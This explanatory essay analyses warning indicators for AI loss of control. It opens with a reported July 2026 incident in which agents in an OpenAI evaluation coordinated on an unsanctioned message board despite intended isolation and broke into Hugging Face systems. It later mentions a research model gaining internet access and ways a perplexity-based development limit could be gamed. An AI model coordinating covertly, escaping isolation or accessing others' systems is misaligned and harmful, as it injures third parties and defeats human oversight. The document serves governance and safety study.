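In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated attack over several days that involved an unsanctioned message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 of the agents coordinated even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. People could still stop the agents, so the break-in was a precursor to a loss of control. Researchers can also use it for a simple check of which measures had changed beforehand and which of those the public could see.

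| Measure | What had changed | When the public could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Test recognition | Models behaved better when they noticed an evaluation | September 2025 |
| Task time horizon | From 1.5 hours in March 2025 to at least 16 for Mythos Preview | By June 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | From low single digits in early 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | June 2026 |
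| Share of Anthropic's research led by Claude | From under 1% in February to 26% in August | September 2026 |
| Pace of Anthropic's capability gains | Roughly doubled, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fell faster over about the past year | November 2026 |

The measures public before July had all moved in the expected direction, but time horizons had been lengthening for years and would have given much the same warning in any earlier month. They suggested that agents were becoming capable of longer and more complex actions, but did not indicate when one would cause serious trouble.

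The figures on acceleration might have been more useful, but they came out two to four months after the break-in. Also, most of them describe Anthropic, while the agents belonged to OpenAI. One company's figures are useful evidence about another only if both are advancing in similar ways.

The Loss of Control Observatory's daily count of public reports roughly halved between March and June, so anyone relying on it would have been wrongly reassured going into July.

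Two careful assessors could disagree by three levels about where the break-in falls on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale. It could count as level 1 because it began in an evaluation. But it also combined at least two indicators, which would make it level 3: unauthorised access to resources, and manipulation, which the institute defines to include coordination between AI systems that circumvents human control. If unauthorised access to another company's systems counts as measurable harm, it was level 4.

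A count of messages between supposedly isolated agents might have given the clearest warning, because the agents had to communicate before they could coordinate. The expected number was zero, so even a few messages would have justified an investigation. The warning would probably have come only days ahead, and none of the public measures counted these messages.

One event can't show how often a measure gives a false alarm. Agents may have exchanged harmless messages in many other tests, and someone choosing measures after the fact will always find one that would have worked. It would be fairer to fix the measures and thresholds now, then score them on the next serious incident and the quiet months before it.

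### How quickly a company can stop

OpenAI's pauses give some evidence about response times. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reported on August 18, 2026 that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. If the pause was a response to the July break-in, it came 18 to 48 days later, depending on which day in July one counts from.

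OpenAI later paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Most of the delay therefore comes from noticing a problem, working out what it means and deciding to stop, rather than from stopping the machines. In Gan's full-speed path, a company that took a month over these steps, starting at month 17, would run a 48 percent risk of catastrophe before it acted. A company could shorten the delay by deciding in advance which readings trigger a pause and who may order one.

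Both pauses were also voluntary and followed events that OpenAI already knew about. They show that a leading company can halt important work for about two weeks, but they aren't evidence that it would stop for several months because an index was rising, or that its competitors would too.

### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to limit AI development. When a model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss, which is lower for better models, is the average of -ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 means a perplexity of 7.4, as if the model were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

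Under the proposal, companies would adopt shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

Perplexity has strengths as a warning measure. Developers can calculate it before a model's release, and press attention doesn't affect it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

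One is that perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the comparisons Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
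| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argues that companies could make the loss look worse with almost no drawback. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, where a very capable model never produces the letter Z. Because it gives zero probability to anything containing that letter, its perplexity is infinite. A subtler version might give a probability of one in a trillion to a symbol that makes up 1 percent of the test text. That would add up to 0.28 to the average loss and raise perplexity by as much as 32 percent, without making the model worse at anything else.

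Auditors would probably catch a trick this crude by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model to recover hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues are less sure that auditors would catch changes that might have an innocent purpose, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens.

A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, and evidence suggests that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore raise the hazard without any change in perplexity.

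This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. It would also make a hazard model less accurate. Suppose a modeller had estimated how the rate of precursors changed as loss fell. Under a limit, loss would stop falling, so the old relationship would predict a constant rate even as reinforcement learning made models more capable. Companies might also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If the limit ended, capability could jump, bringing whatever step hazard comes with a large, rapid advance.

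Larsen and colleagues raise most of these problems themselves and still favour the proposal. They think perplexity is harder to game than a requirement for a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number, and that a third party could build a shared test for all companies. They expect an imperfect limit to buy some time, and companies could amend it as problems appeared. But they also find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the limit would not keep progress slow for long.

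Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company that deliberately worsened its model's perplexity would then also have to hide the model's performance on ordinary tasks, which is harder when customers can test it. If perplexity held steady while capability scores kept rising, as they did from GPT-4o to o1, regulators would know that the limit was no longer holding capability back. They could also keep a few measures out of the rules, so that companies had less reason to distort them.
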